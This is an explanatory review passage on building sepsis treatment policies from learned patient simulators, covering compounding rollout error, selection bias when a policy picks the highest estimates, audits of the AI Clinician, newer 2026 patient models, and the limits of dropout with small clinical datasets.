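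*Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Misra, Kim and Littman, 2019) examines one remedy, a model that predicts the state several steps ahead directly from the starting state and the planned actions, without feeding its own predictions back in. In the paper's bound, one of the two sources of error then grows with H − 1 instead of H(H − 1)/2, which for H = 20 is 19 instead of 190. The other source still grows with H(H − 1)/2. In a simulated moon-landing task, the multi-step model had lower errors than the one-step model.

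The remedy makes gaps in patient records a bigger problem, because a multi-step model has to learn from whole sequences of doses, and most of them will be missing. The usual grid of 25 dose combinations gives 625 two-step sequences and 15,625 three-step sequences. A one-step model can simulate a sequence that no doctor ever gave by combining steps that doctors did give.

### States that no patient has been in

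The bound on blood pressure holds only if the one-step error stays below e in every state the rollout visits. Tests on held-out patients measure this error only in recorded states. After a few wrong predictions, a rollout may reach a state unlike any recorded one, where the error could be far larger than e.

Suppose a network predicts each measurement slightly wrong, and after five steps the simulated patient has very low blood pressure but a normal heart rate, normal lactate and plenty of urine. Hardly any real patients look like this, so the network predicts the next state without data to constrain it. That prediction may be even less realistic, which takes the rollout further from the records. The AI Clinician's table cannot create new states this way because each prediction is one of its 752 states. However, it can move a simulated patient into a state where doctors rarely gave the dose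 that the policy now selects.

Lambert and colleagues found that their models of simulated robots were more accurate where the training data were denser. One-step errors were lower late in each run, when the controllers had steadied the robots near a target and the data contained many similar states. In the artificial systems, however, errors did not rise in the later, more thinly covered parts of a run, which surprised the researchers.

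*Clin-JEPA* (Yang, Arora and colleagues, 2026) shows how little we can learn from a patient model's one-step error. The researchers used a language model to convert each hour of an intensive-care record into a list of 4,096 numbers, and trained a second network to predict the next hour's list. They compared the second network's errors with those of a simple rule that assumes the patient stays exactly the same.

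Before the last phase of training, the network's error was 0.87 times that of the simple rule at one hour ahead and 404 times that of the rule at 48 hours. The researchers then trained the network further, this time partly on its own predictions, over two-step rollouts. The 48-hour ratio fell to 0.87, but the one-hour ratio barely changed, to 0.82, so anyone comparing only one-hour predictions would have missed the improvement at 48 hours. The researchers attribute the recovery to this last phase, which trained the network on the kind of input it would receive in use.

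### The 2018 sepsis model

Raghu and colleagues ran into most of these problems in one of the first attempts to train a sepsis policy on a neural transition model. Their data started up to 24 hours before the onset of sepsis and ended 48 hours after it, and each state was a list of 198 numbers.

The recurrent network had the lowest error (0.122), followed by the feedforward network (0.171) and linear regression (0.195). A Bayesian network, which predicts a range of possible outcomes and so gives a measure of its own uncertainty, had the highest error (0.220).

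The paper rejects the recurrent network because its early predictions were poor. Its average error was low because its predictions late in the stay were very accurate, but in a rollout the early errors would carry into those later predictions. Choosing the feedforward network, which had the second-best score, was therefore reasonable, though the paper gives no rollout comparison to show how much the choice helped.

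The researchers tested the feedforward network over longer periods by starting it from a patient's first recorded state, feeding it the doses doctors had given, and comparing its predicted SOFA scores with the real ones. It followed the general trend in some examples but not others. Real scores often stayed the same for several steps and then jumped, a pattern the network could not reproduce well. Accuracy worsened as the rollouts got longer. The researchers concluded that the model "may be sufficiently accurate" to help find better policies but needed more work.

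They trained the policy on rollouts of ten steps. By the formula above, stopping at ten steps instead of twenty halves the largest possible error when L = 1 and cuts it by almost three quarters when L = 1.1. But ten steps cover 40 hours, and patients spent an average of about 58 hours in intensive care. Any harm that would appear after the first 40 hours of a rollout could not influence the policy.

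The model was also less accurate for patients with low and high SOFA scores than for those in between. The researchers attributed this to a weak signal in the mildest cases and a lot of randomness in the sickest. They therefore tried policies that used the learned doses in some severity groups and the clinicians' policy in the others. They estimated the value of each combined policy from the records in three ways. Two methods give more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembled the new policy, and one of these also uses a fitted estimate of value. The third, the "approximate model" estimator, uses only the fitted estimate.

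| Low severity | Medium severity | High severity | Weighted records | Weighted records plus fitted value | Fitted value alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | Learned | 10.8 | 11.5 | 9.33 |
| Learned | Learned | Clinicians | 11.7 | 11.8 | 9.35 |
| Clinicians | Learned | Clinicians | 12.1 | 12.8 | 9.35 |
| Learned | Clinicians | Learned | 7.63 | 7.58 | 9.34 |
| Clinicians | Clinicians | Clinicians | 10.2 | 9.87 | 9.36 |

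The blend that uses learned doses only for medium severity, where the transition model was most accurate, ranks best on both weighted estimates. The policy that uses learned doses only in the mildest and the sickest patients ranks worst. One would expect this pattern if errors in the transition model had caused the policy to learn poor doses.

The fitted estimate doesn't support that reading. It puts all five policies within 0.03 of each other, with the clinicians' policy marginally ahead. It also seems too crude to show which policy is best. It valued the clinicians' policy at 9.36, but the average reward they achieved in the data was 9.90, an error 18 times as large as the range of its estimates. The weighted methods came closer for the clinicians' policy, at 10.2 and 9.87, but that policy is the easiest to evaluate because the records show what happens under it. The study is best read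 as an early sign that a policy should defer to doctors where its model is unreliable, and it is only weak evidence that the blended policy would have saved lives.

### Longer rollouts with larger models

Mu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EHRWorld*, simulated whole hospital stays with language models trained on episodes from MIMIC-IV. They assembled 110,513 episodes, with about 17.5 million events, and held 579 episodes out of training. At each step in a stay, the model receives the tests and treatments that doctors ordered and predicts the test results. The predicted results then become part of the patient's history for the next step.

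The researchers tested the models on the held-out episodes in two ways. In next-step prediction, the history contained the real results, and in full-trajectory prediction, it contained the model's own earlier predictions. The difference between the two scores measures how much accuracy the models lose as their errors compound. The researchers also compared their largest model, with 14 billion parameters, with general language models that weren't specially trained on these records. The strongest of these was OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which newer models have since superseded.

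| | EHRWorld, next step | EHRWorld, full stay | GPT-5.2, next step | GPT-5.2, full stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical results within 25 per cent | 0.806 | 0.716 | 0.789 | 0.674 |
| Normal or abnormal status | 0.784 | 0.667 | 0.741 | 0.627 |
| Non-numerical results, such as bacterial cultures | 0.928 | 0.913 | 0.620 | 0.553 |
| Average | 0.839 | 0.765 | 0.717 | 0.618 |

EHRWorld kept about 91 per cent of its average score over a full stay (the paper prints 92.6, which does not match its own averages), while GPT-5.2 kept 86 per cent. Most of this advantage came from the non-numerical results. For numbers such as blood counts, EHRWorld kept 89 per cent and GPT-5.2 kept 85. Mu and colleagues plot blood chloride as an example over eight rounds of simulation. GPT-5.2's error grew faster than EHRWorld's, which widened the gap between them.

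The tolerance of 25 per cent is generous for a quantity that the body regulates tightly, such as chloride. Normal chloride is roughly 96 to 106 millimoles per litre, so a rule that always predicted 100 would count as correct for any true value from 80 to 133, which covers nearly every patient. The comparison included only language models, not simple rules such as predicting a constant or repeating the last reading. Such rules did well in the work by Lambert and colleagues, so it is hard to say how much of EHRWorld's accuracy reflects knowledge of how patients change.

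EHRWorld also starts with information that no doctor has at admission. Its description of the patient includes the diagnoses, and the reasons for them, from the summary doctors write at discharge. If that summary names a bloodstream infection, the result of a blood culture two days into the stay is much easier to predict. The diagnoses also remain correct throughout the rollout, however far the simulated measurements drift, which may be one reason the non-numerical score falls so little. Yang and colleagues left discharge diagnoses out of Clin-JEPA to avoid giving the model information from later in the stay.

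In Clin-JEPA's final rollout test, the model received the first 24 hours of a segment of a patient's record and predicted up to 48 more, one hour at a time. Segments could begin well after admission. The data came from 84,497 stays in MIMIC-IV, and the test covered 39,127 segments, some of them overlapping. The main result was a "predictor degradation" of 1.06, compared with 1.23 and 1.36 for two models whose encoders had never learned from the prediction task. Versions of Clin-JEPA without parts of its training schedule scored between 6.3 and 66.

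A degradation of 1.06 here corresponds to a 121 per cent increase in error, not 6 per cent. The researchers divide the model's error by that of a rule that assumes no change, whose error also grows over time as patients move away from where they started. This is sensible, because a prediction two days ahead is harder than one an hour ahead, but it compares the model with a rule that is itself poor at 48 hours.

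Clin-JEPA had a much smaller advantage over another simple rule, which gave every patient the average state for that hour. After 48 hours of simulation, the model's average error was 1,297 in its own units, about 1 per cent lower than the rule's 1,312. One of the comparison models had a worse degradation score but beat its best simple rule by nearly 9 per cent. The units differ between models, so this doesn't prove that it simulates patients better, but the comparison does show that a rollout can be stable and carry little information about the individual.

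### Low error under the treatments doctors gave

All three groups tested their rollouts with the treatments from the records. Raghu and colleagues used the recorded doses, EHRWorld received the real sequence of orders, and Clin-JEPA received the treatments given in each simulated hour. These treatments give the model information about the real patient, which corrects some of the compounding error. If a doctor starts a vasopressor at hour 30, for example, the patient's blood pressure has probably fallen, and the model can lower its prediction even if its simulation had drifted too high.

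Clin-JEPA's other results suggest how strong this effect can be. The researchers used the model to predict 34 outcomes, with and without the simulated hours. For death in intensive care within 24 hours, adding the simulation more than doubled a score for detecting rare events, from 0.272 to 0.604, where 1 is perfect. The two comparison models gained about as much, from 0.276 to 0.606 and from 0.233 to 0.587, although their predictions degraded faster. All three models received the record of what doctors did during those 24 hours, including when they escalated or stopped treatment, and the simplest explanation is that much of the gain came from that record.

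A new policy chooses doses from the simulated patient's state. Unlike recorded doses, its choices contain no information about how a real patient is doing, so an error in the simulation goes uncorrected. Tests that use recorded treatment are therefore likely to understate how far a rollout would drift under a learned policy.

A low error also doesn't show that the model has learned what treatment does. In the earlier hospital example, the model without severity would predict death rates correctly as long as the same doctors chose the treatments, but it would still recommend withholding a treatment that saves lives. Fan and colleagues treat forecasting, simulating a chosen treatment and comparing treatments as separate capabilities, and warn against taking one as evidence of another.

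Both 2026 papers acknowledge this limit. Mu and colleagues did not test whether EHRWorld helps anyone choose a treatment, and they leave comparisons between treatments to later work. Yang and colleagues have run Clin-JEPA only under the treatments doctors gave. They call simulating other treatments the natural next experiment and say it would have to account for confounding by indication.

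## How does a policy come to exploit the model's mistakes?

A wrong prediction does more damage once an algorithm uses it to choose treatments. To build a policy, the algorithm compares the available doses and picks the one with the best predicted result. That dose may be the most effective, or it may be the one whose benefit the model overestimates most, and the algorithm cannot tell which from the predictions alone. The policy can therefore choose some treatments only because the model is wrong about them, which is called *model exploitation*.

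Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to correct such mistakes, because trying an overrated action produces a poor result, which lowers the action's estimated value. With a fixed set of records, nobody tries the overrated dose, so its estimated value stays too high.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

Suppose three treatments work equally well, and a researcher's estimate of each is as likely to be too high as too low. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three is not, because it usually belongs to the treatment with the luckiest error. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave the effect its name. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, states it as an inequality:

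$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_a X_a\right]\ge\max_a\,\mathbb{E}[X_a]$$

Here $X_a$ is the estimated value of treatment a, and the left side is the average of the highest estimate. If every estimate is right on average, the right side is the true value of the best treatment. Picking the maximum therefore inflates the estimate even when the model has no bias.

The size of the effect depends on how far apart the treatments' true values are. The table gives figures that Smith and Winkler (2007) published in a correction to their paper, for three options with evenly spaced true values. The first two columns are in standard deviations of the estimation error.

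| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Sepsis dosing is probably near the top of this table. Estimates from a dozen patients are noisy, and Park and colleagues suspected that the doses doctors use work about equally well.

More options make the problem worse. With 25 equally good options, the average overestimate rises from 0.85 to almost 2 standard deviations. Suppose doctors gave each of 25 dose combinations to 12 patients, and the true survival rate is 80 per cent for every combination. Any one combination has a 7 per cent chance that all 12 of its patients survive, but there is an 83 per cent chance that this happens for at least one of the 25. The policy would pick that one, with an estimated survival of 100 per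 cent.

If the treatments are equally good, the choice harms nobody and only the estimate is wrong. Patients are harmed when a worse treatment looks best by chance, which is most likely with treatments that few patients received, because results from small samples vary most.

### How selection and compounding combine

Compounding error occurs when a model is rolled out over several steps, even if it simulates exactly the doses that doctors gave. Selection bias comes from searching for the treatment that the model predicts will work best, and it can mislead a policy even in a single decision. A policy trained over many simulated steps is exposed to both.

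One reason is that the algorithm works backwards from the last step, valuing each state by the dose with the highest estimate. An overestimate at the last step therefore enters the estimates for the step before, where the algorithm takes another maximum. Suppose there are three equally good doses at every step, and each estimate has a fresh random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point of survival. Each maximum adds 0.85 points on average, so over 20 steps the estimated survival ends up 17 points too high. For a fixed policy, the same errors would partly cancel, leaving a typical error of 4.5 points, equally likely to be in either direction.

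*On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (2021) describes the same asymmetry in model-free learning, where choosing the action with the highest estimated value spreads overestimates more readily than underestimates.

An example in *Reinforcement Learning* shows how this can reverse a decision. One action ends the task with a reward of 0. The other leads to a second state with many possible actions, each giving a random reward with a mean of −0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, so ending the task is better. If the second state has ten actions and the algorithm has tried each 100 times, the highest of the ten averages will typically be about +0.05, and the algorithm will take the worse path. Similarly, an unnecessary drug could look worthwhile because it leads to states with many poorly measured options.

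The search also changes which states a rollout visits. Suppose a model wrongly predicts rapid recovery from one rare state. Under the clinicians' doses, few simulated patients reach that state, so the error hardly affects the average predicted outcome. But a policy trained on the model will choose doses that lead there. As those doses take the rollout further from recorded patients, the model's other errors are likely to grow.

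Overestimates can arise even when the model is perfect. In *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) gave several existing methods a perfect model of some standard simulated control tasks, and the methods failed on most of the tasks. The researchers traced the failures to short rollouts, which are used to limit compounding error. Some states can then be reached only at the last step of a rollout. The algorithm uses estimated values for those states but never tries an action from them, so it never corrects the estimates, and the policy drifts towards states whose values are too high.

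The AI Clinician does not have this fault because policy iteration recomputes the value of every state in its table. Neural patient models that rely on short rollouts may have it.

### Reading simulated patients against their notes

Ji and colleagues looked for exploitable errors in the AI Clinician with a method they called trajectory inspection. They used their rebuilt version of the system to simulate courses of up to 20 steps for individual patients. A reader could then compare each simulated course with the patient's recorded measurements and doctors' notes.

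The researchers used two rules to find suspicious cases among thousands of patients. To find surprisingly aggressive treatment, they looked for states in which doctors had chosen the policy's recommendation at most 1 per cent of the time, and found 15. To find surprisingly good predictions, they ran five rollouts per patient for each starting state, compared the simulated rewards with the real ones, and picked from the states with the largest differences.

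The first rule identified a woman who was recovering from coronary bypass surgery. She had received fluids and vasopressors soon after the operation, and by 20 hours into her stay doctors had greatly reduced or stopped both. Her state was mostly normal, with a slightly raised white-cell count. Doctors most often gave patients in this state 30 millilitres of fluid over four hours, roughly enough to keep a drip open, and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 millilitres of fluid and a vasopressor at 0.13 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

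According to her notes, a scan had already shown signs of fluid in her lungs, and her doctors were giving her diuretics to remove fluid. She left intensive care the day after surgery and went home on the fifth day. Ji and colleagues thought the policy's doses would probably have raised her risk of fluid overload.

The simulated courses were also implausible. In two of the five, she left intensive care within four hours of restarting vasopressors, and in most she was still on them when she left. Doctors normally wean a patient off these drugs and watch for a relapse before the patient leaves intensive care. Her real blood pressure had risen soon after an earlier dose, as expected from a drug that acts within half an hour, but in the simulations it barely changed at the next step.

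The second rule led to a man who had collapsed. Doctors drained more than a litre of fluid from around his right lung and later found stage IIIA lung cancer. Twelve days after the model's data ended, he, his family and his doctors chose comfort care, and he died shortly afterwards. All five simulations predicted that he would be alive at 90 days. Two simulations ended after four hours and another after twelve, though the average stay in intensive care is 3.3 days. The policy had proposed restricting fluids and vasopressors, which would not have treated the tumour.

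A rule that selects patients who did worse than predicted will find some even if the model is accurate, because some patients with good prospects die. Ji and colleagues accepted that two cases could not prove a general fault, and used them to decide what to check in the whole dataset.

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, made similar comparisons with simulated patients. A learned model in that paper also predicted a quick discharge, but after treatment stopped.

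### Six patients who all survived

Of the 161 patients who received the usual treatment in the surgical patient's state, 148 (92 per cent) survived. All six who received the policy's preferred treatment survived. The model rated the rare treatment higher because its calculation does not account for the number of patients behind each estimate.

If the rare treatment were no better than the usual one, the chance that all six patients would survive is

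$$0.92^6\approx0.61$$

The most likely result is therefore that all six patients survive, even if the treatment has no advantage. If the treatment saved only 80 per cent of patients, all six would still survive about 26 per cent of the time.

The search is even more likely to find a lucky record because it can choose among several rare treatments. Suppose doctors gave five rare treatments to six patients each, and each treatment saves only 80 per cent of patients. Each has a 26 per cent chance of a perfect record, so the chance that at least one has a perfect record is 1 − (1 − 0.26)⁵, or 78 per cent. In most such cases, the policy would replace a treatment that saves 92 per cent of patients with one that saves 80 per cent.

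(Strictly, the model credits the treatment with the values of the states these six patients reached next, but six transitions are no more reliable than six outcomes.)

The six patients' survival could be due to luck, but it could also reflect the reason they were given vasopressors, a form of confounding by indication. Patients often need vasopressors briefly after heart surgery, and most recover well. If several of the six were surgical patients, the model could not adjust for this because it has no variable for surgery.

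Ji and colleagues then looked at the 100 states in which doctors had chosen the policy's recommendation least often. These states make up 26.2 per cent of all transitions in the training data.

| In these 100 states | Policy's choice | Doctors' most frequent choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of observations | 6.4 | 154.5 |
| Share of doctors' decisions | 1.5% | 35.7% |
| States in which it includes a vasopressor | 87 | 1 |

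In 49 of the 100 states, the policy recommended a vasopressor dose in the upper half of the doses that doctors gave. An average of 6.4 observations is just above the AI Clinician's cut-off of five.

This apparent strong preference for vasopressors may be partly a side effect of choosing rare treatments. Twenty of the 25 dose combinations include a vasopressor. If the usual choice is a combination without one, a random pick from the other 24 would include a vasopressor 83 per cent of the time and a large dose 42 per cent of the time. The policy's figures of 87 and 49 per cent are not much higher. The comparison is rough, because doctors had not given all 24 combinations often enough for them to be available in every state, but it suggests that the recommendations in these states are weak evidence for giving more vasopressors.

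Choudhary and colleagues used a cut-off of 20 in their simulator, which would exclude the six-patient treatment. With 20 patients, a treatment that saves 80 per cent has about a 7 per cent chance of an observed survival rate above 92 per cent, compared with 26 per cent with six patients.

Even then, it is hard to tell how much of the policy's advantage is real. In the simulator, random dosing gives 78 per cent survival and the best policy gives 88 per cent. In the AI Clinician's data, 77.5 per cent of patients survived, so random dosing in the simulator does about as well as the doctors did. Either the choice among these doses matters little or the model has missed its effect. In both cases, some of the best policy's ten-point gain over random dosing is likely to be selection bias.

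### How cutting off the records made patients leave early

The early discharges came from how the AI Clinician's data represent the end of a stay. The published code keeps at most 20 steps per patient, from 28 hours before the onset of sepsis to 52 hours after it. Many patients were still in intensive care at the end of that period, but the code adds a final transition to each of their records, from the last recorded state straight to survival or death, depending on whether the patient was alive at 90 days.

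A patient may be on a high dose of vasopressor at step 20, spend another week in intensive care and survive. In the processed data, this patient goes from severe illness to survival in one step. The transition table doesn't track the time step, so it combines this record with those of patients who were in the same state at step 3. A simulated patient who enters that state early therefore has some chance of moving directly to survival.

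A simple case shows how much this can distort a simulation. Suppose 100 patients all stay in the same state for 20 steps and then survive. Their records contain 2,000 steps, of which 100 lead to survival, so the table gives a 5 per cent chance of leaving the state at every step. In a simulation, 23 per cent of patients leave within five steps and 62 per cent leave before the twentieth, although none of the real patients left that early.

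Checking the average length of stay would not reveal the problem. With a 5 per cent chance of ending at each step, simulated stays last 20 steps on average, the same as in the data, because a few very long stays offset the many short ones.

Ji and colleagues found this pattern in the rebuilt AI Clinician. Many recorded stays were cut off, and every record still running at the last step ended there. The model matched the total number of endings by overestimating the chance of leaving at earlier steps. The lengths of recorded stays formed a rough bell shape, whereas the number of simulated stays declined with length.

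### Faults in the search and faults in the data

If a fault persists when the simulation uses the clinicians' policy, the search for a better policy cannot have caused it. Ji and colleagues simulated the clinicians' policy to find the source of early discharges and still saw too many short stays, so the fault came from the data preparation. The search did cause the algorithm to choose treatments with only six observations, because the small samples were harmless until it started picking the highest estimates.

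The two faults can also reinforce each other, because false endings can inflate the apparent benefit of rare treatments the most. Suppose six patients received a treatment, and one of them received it in the last recorded step and was alive at 90 days. The table would give that treatment a 17 per cent chance of ending the stay in survival within four hours. One such patient among 161 would add only 0.6 per cent.

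The discharges on vasopressors probably have both causes. Of the 8,271 training records that ended in discharge and survival, 4.9 per cent ended with the patient on a vasopressor, compared with 52.8 per cent of simulated stays with the same outcome. For large doses, the figures were 2.6 and 31.2 per cent.

Data preparation allowed some survivors' records to end on a vasopressor. The AI Clinician records the highest vasopressor dose in each four-hour step, so a patient who received the drug only at the start of the last step appears to leave while still taking it. The code also cut off some records while patients were still under treatment. But even among the 1,714 survivors whose records were cut off, only 10.3 per cent ended on a vasopressor, about a fifth of the share in the simulation.

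The learned policy probably accounts for much of the rest. It prescribes vasopressors more often than clinicians do, so more simulated patients are taking them when the model ends their stay. Ji and colleagues did not report the same figure for simulations under the clinicians' policy, which would have shown how much the search contributed.

The other problems seem to come from the model and its data. The surgical patient's blood pressure did not respond because the model predicted it badly. The man's unlikely survival probably had more to do with missing information. The published code omits an index of other illnesses that the original paper lists among its variables, and the model could not distinguish a patient with advanced lung cancer from one who had only an infection.

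### What the AI Clinician's developers have said

Komorowski and colleagues, who developed the system, had answered some of these points in 2019, before the trajectory study, in a reply to other critics. They wrote that their system "does not suggest rare decisions that were nearly never taken in real life". In support, they reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5 per cent of the time. In the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, doctors had chosen it 5 per cent of the time or less. The later findings about the 100 rarest recommendations are consistent with these figures but inconsistent with the developers' claim.

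The reply also defended the transition model by citing the close match between simulated and real average lengths of stay. Ji and colleagues pointed out that an average can hide the mismatch they found, and the reply's figures suggest that it did. The reply gives a standard deviation of 0.23 steps for the simulations, which the developers ran in batches of 2,500. If 0.23 describes the variation between batch averages, the standard deviation of individual stays was 50 times as large (the square root of 2,500), or about 11.5 steps, compared with 3.75 in the data.

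*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) comes closest to a later answer. Some of the same developers worked on it, though it does not cite the trajectory work. It defines four hazards, such as giving no vasopressor and little or no fluid to a patient with very low blood pressure. Doctors made a hazardous choice in 21,489 of 984,269 decisions, and the original AI Clinician would have made one in 20,079. The researchers then subtracted 30 points from the reward for each hazardous choice and retrained the system, which reduced the number to 18,929.

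These checks would have missed the surgical patient. The hazard for excessive vasopressors applies only above 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute in a patient with high blood pressure, and her recommended dose was 0.13. The hazard for excessive fluid starts at 240 millilitres an hour, and her recommended rate was 212. Retraining made the policy recommend low-dose vasopressors more often.

The study also estimated a value of 99.5 for the original policy and 0 for the clinicians' policy. If survival still counted as plus 100 and death as minus 100, then ignoring discounting, 99.5 means that about 399 of every 400 patients survive, and 0 means that half die. So high a survival rate is not believable for sepsis, and a death rate of half does not fit the 22.5 per cent mortality in the original data. A search that had collected favourable errors would be expected to produce an estimate this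 close to the maximum, although the evaluation method may also be at fault.

### Audits of newer sepsis policies

The tendency to choose rare treatments also appears in recent model-free work. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compares two policies that use the same kind of value estimate. The first picks the highest-valued of all 25 dose combinations, while the second picks from a few candidates proposed by a model that imitates doctors. To evaluate each policy, the researchers divided its probability of giving the recorded dose by the doctors' probability, and capped large ratios. The cap applied more often to the first policy, a sign that it had moved further from what doctors do.

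*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (Ren and Liao, 2026) tested policies by raising only the lactate level in patients' records and checking whether the recommended treatment increased, as guidelines would suggest. One policy recommended about 10 per cent more treatment, but another, a transformer called MedDT, recommended about 15 per cent less at moderate to high lactate levels.

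This fault cannot come from a search for high values, because Ren and Liao trained MedDT only to reproduce doctors' doses. They attribute it to dying patients, whose lactate is often very high when doctors withdraw treatment. This is plausible, but Ren and Liao could not confirm it because the records do not label comfort care. Raising lactate without changing blood pressure also creates combinations that few real patients have. In addition, the researchers themselves designed the policy that passed.

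MedDT nevertheless did better on both standard measures. It matched doctors' doses more closely, with a mean squared error of 0.0098 against 0.0742, and had a slightly higher estimated value, 65.29 against 63.43. A researcher who relied on those scores would have chosen MedDT, even though it gives less treatment as lactate rises.

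## Can dropout make up for having few patients?

Estimates based on very few patients are easily wrong, which is why the AI Clinician recommended a treatment that only six patients had received. Neural networks fitted to small datasets have a related weakness, overfitting, and *dropout* is a standard way to reduce it. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units of the network during training. Some researchers also leave it on afterwards and use the variation between repeated predictions as a measure of uncertainty. Dropout can reduce overfitting, but it provides no evidence about treatments the patients did not receive.

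### One patient under several masks

Suppose a small network predicts how much a patient's blood pressure will rise after a dose of vasopressor. Its last hidden layer has four units, which contribute 4, 2, 3 and 1 mmHg to the prediction, for a total of 10 mmHg. The recorded rise was 12 mmHg. Without dropout, the prediction is 2 mmHg too low, so training raises all four contributions a little.

With dropout, the computer draws a random *mask* each time it processes the record. The prediction becomes

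$$\hat y=\sum_i \frac{m_i\,c_i}{1-p}$$

where $c_i$ is the contribution of unit i, p is the dropout rate, and $m_i$ is 0 with probability p and 1 otherwise. Dividing by 1 − p makes up for the missing units. At a rate of 50 per cent, about half the units are off, so the others count double. The table shows four of the 16 possible masks.

| Units left on | Prediction | Error | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|
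| 1 and 3 | 14 mmHg | 2 too high | Lowers contributions 1 and 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 6 mmHg | 6 too low | Raises contributions 2 and 4 |
| 1 and 2 | 12 mmHg | None | No change |
| 3 and 4 | 8 mmHg | 4 too low | Raises contributions 3 and 4 |

One patient's record therefore produces many different corrections. After training, researchers normally switch all the units back on. In this example, the full network gives 10 mmHg, which is also the average over all 16 thinned networks. In a network with several layers, the full network's output only approximates that average.

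Averaging the squared error over all the masks shows what dropout does to the fit:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(y-\hat y)^2\right]=\Big(y-\sum_i c_i\Big)^2+\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_i c_i^2$$

The first term is the ordinary error, here 4. The second is a penalty, here 30, which is smaller when the prediction is spread across many units. A prediction of 10 mmHg from a single unit would have a penalty of 100, compared with 25 if four units contributed equally. This limits how far the network can use a few specialised units to fit the peculiarities of a few patients.

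### When dropout weakens adjustment

The same penalty can do harm when inputs are correlated, as treatment and severity are. *Deep Insights*, a chapter of Yarin Gal's doctoral thesis, solves linear regression with dropout on the inputs. The solution gives less weight to the correlations between inputs, but adjusting for confounding depends on those correlations.

In the earlier example of a hospital with 500 mild and 500 severe cases, an ordinary linear regression on treatment and severity correctly estimates that treatment lowers the death rate by 11 percentage points on average. If dropout replaces each input with its mean value 10 per cent of the time, the estimated benefit falls to about 2 points. At 20 per cent, treatment appears to *raise* the death rate by 3 points. This happens because when dropout removes severity, the regression predicts death from treatment alone, and treated patients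 die more often. More patients would not correct this unless the dropout rate also fell.

This example is extreme because it has only two inputs and strong confounding. A wide network with dropout on its hidden units can represent severity in many units, so dropping a few matters much less. But anyone who applies dropout directly to a patient's measurements should check how it changes the estimated treatment effect.

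### In what sense dropout enlarges a dataset

Image researchers often enlarge a training set by adding shifted or rotated copies of its pictures, which is called *data augmentation*. Bouthillier, Konda and colleagues (2015), in *Dropout as data augmentation*, showed that dropout does something similar. They passed an image through a network with dropout, recorded the activity of the hidden units, and then searched for an altered image that would produce nearly the same activity without dropout.

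To test whether the altered images could replace dropout, the researchers trained networks without it, alternating between the original images and the altered ones. They used 60,000 handwritten digits and 50,000 small photographs. The networks were about as accurate as those trained with dropout, and slightly better on the photographs. The result may not extend to larger networks, because these all had two hidden layers and the researchers showed that a single altered image is unlikely to match the noise in every layer of a large network.

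For a patient model, the equivalent of altering an image is slightly altering a patient's record. For example, a blood pressure of 62 mmHg and a lactate of 3.1 might become 64 and 2.9, while the recorded outcome stays the same. Keeping the label is safe for images of digits, because a slightly distorted 7 is still a 7, but for patients it assumes that the change would not have affected the outcome. If the dose is altered too, the network learns that a slightly different dose would have led to the same result, which may be false and could make the model less sensitive to treatment.

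The altered patients also stay close to recorded ones, so dropout does not widen the data's coverage. Training for 100 passes with fresh masks would turn the six patients who received the AI Clinician's rare treatment into 600 variations, all of them survivors. If nobody had received the treatment, dropout would have no patients to vary.

*Deep Augmentation* (2023) found that using dropout as augmentation throughout a network did not consistently improve results. It worked best in the deeper layers when networks learned without labels, but the pattern reversed in supervised tasks, in which a network learns from known answers, as it does when learning to predict a patient's recorded next state.

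### Dropout in the radiotherapy models

Niraula, Jamaluddin and colleagues, in *Quantum Deep Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Oncology* (2021), used dropout in a transition model for lung-cancer patients. Each of their networks predicts one of a patient's measurements two weeks ahead from five measurements and the radiation dose. Each has three hidden layers of 128 units, with 20 per cent dropout after each layer. The researchers added the dropout "to avoid overfitting" and kept training relatively short for the same reason.

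They had good reason to worry, because the training data came from only 67 patients. Each patient contributed two transitions, one from week 0 to week 2 and one from week 2 to week 4, which gave 134 examples. Based on the published dimensions, each network has about 34,600 adjustable parameters, or more than 250 per example.

The supplement that describes these networks reports no comparison of results with and without dropout, so we can't tell from it how much dropout helped or whether 20 per cent was a good rate. The networks that predict tumour control and lung damage are similar in size, and their published design has no dropout.

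To predict the radiation absorbed by the tumour and lungs, the researchers replaced the network with a formula in which a higher prescribed dose always adds more. This probably improved those two predictions more than dropout could have, because the formula uses knowledge from outside the 67 records.

An earlier lung-cancer system from the same group dealt with the shortage of patients differently. Because the sample was small relative to the networks, Tseng, Luo and colleagues used a generative adversarial network to produce artificial records (*The Role of Machine Learning in Knowledge-Based Response-Adapted Radiotherapy*, 2018).

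### Reading uncertainty from repeated predictions

A model of so few patients would be safer if it could flag its unreliable predictions. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, proposed getting this information by leaving dropout on after training. The network processes the same patient T times, with a new mask each time, and produces predictions $\hat y_1,\dots,\hat y_T$. For a single measurement, their estimates of the mean and variance are

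$$\bar y=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t,\qquad \operatorname{Var}(y)\approx\sigma^2+\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\hat y_t^2-\bar y^2$$

Here σ² is the variation that would remain even with a perfect model, such as measurement noise. The rest is the spread between the thinned networks. The four predictions in the table, 14, 6, 12 and 8 mmHg, have a mean of 10 and a spread of 3.2 (the square root of 110 − 100). Four passes are too few for a good estimate; the spread over all 16 masks is 5.5.

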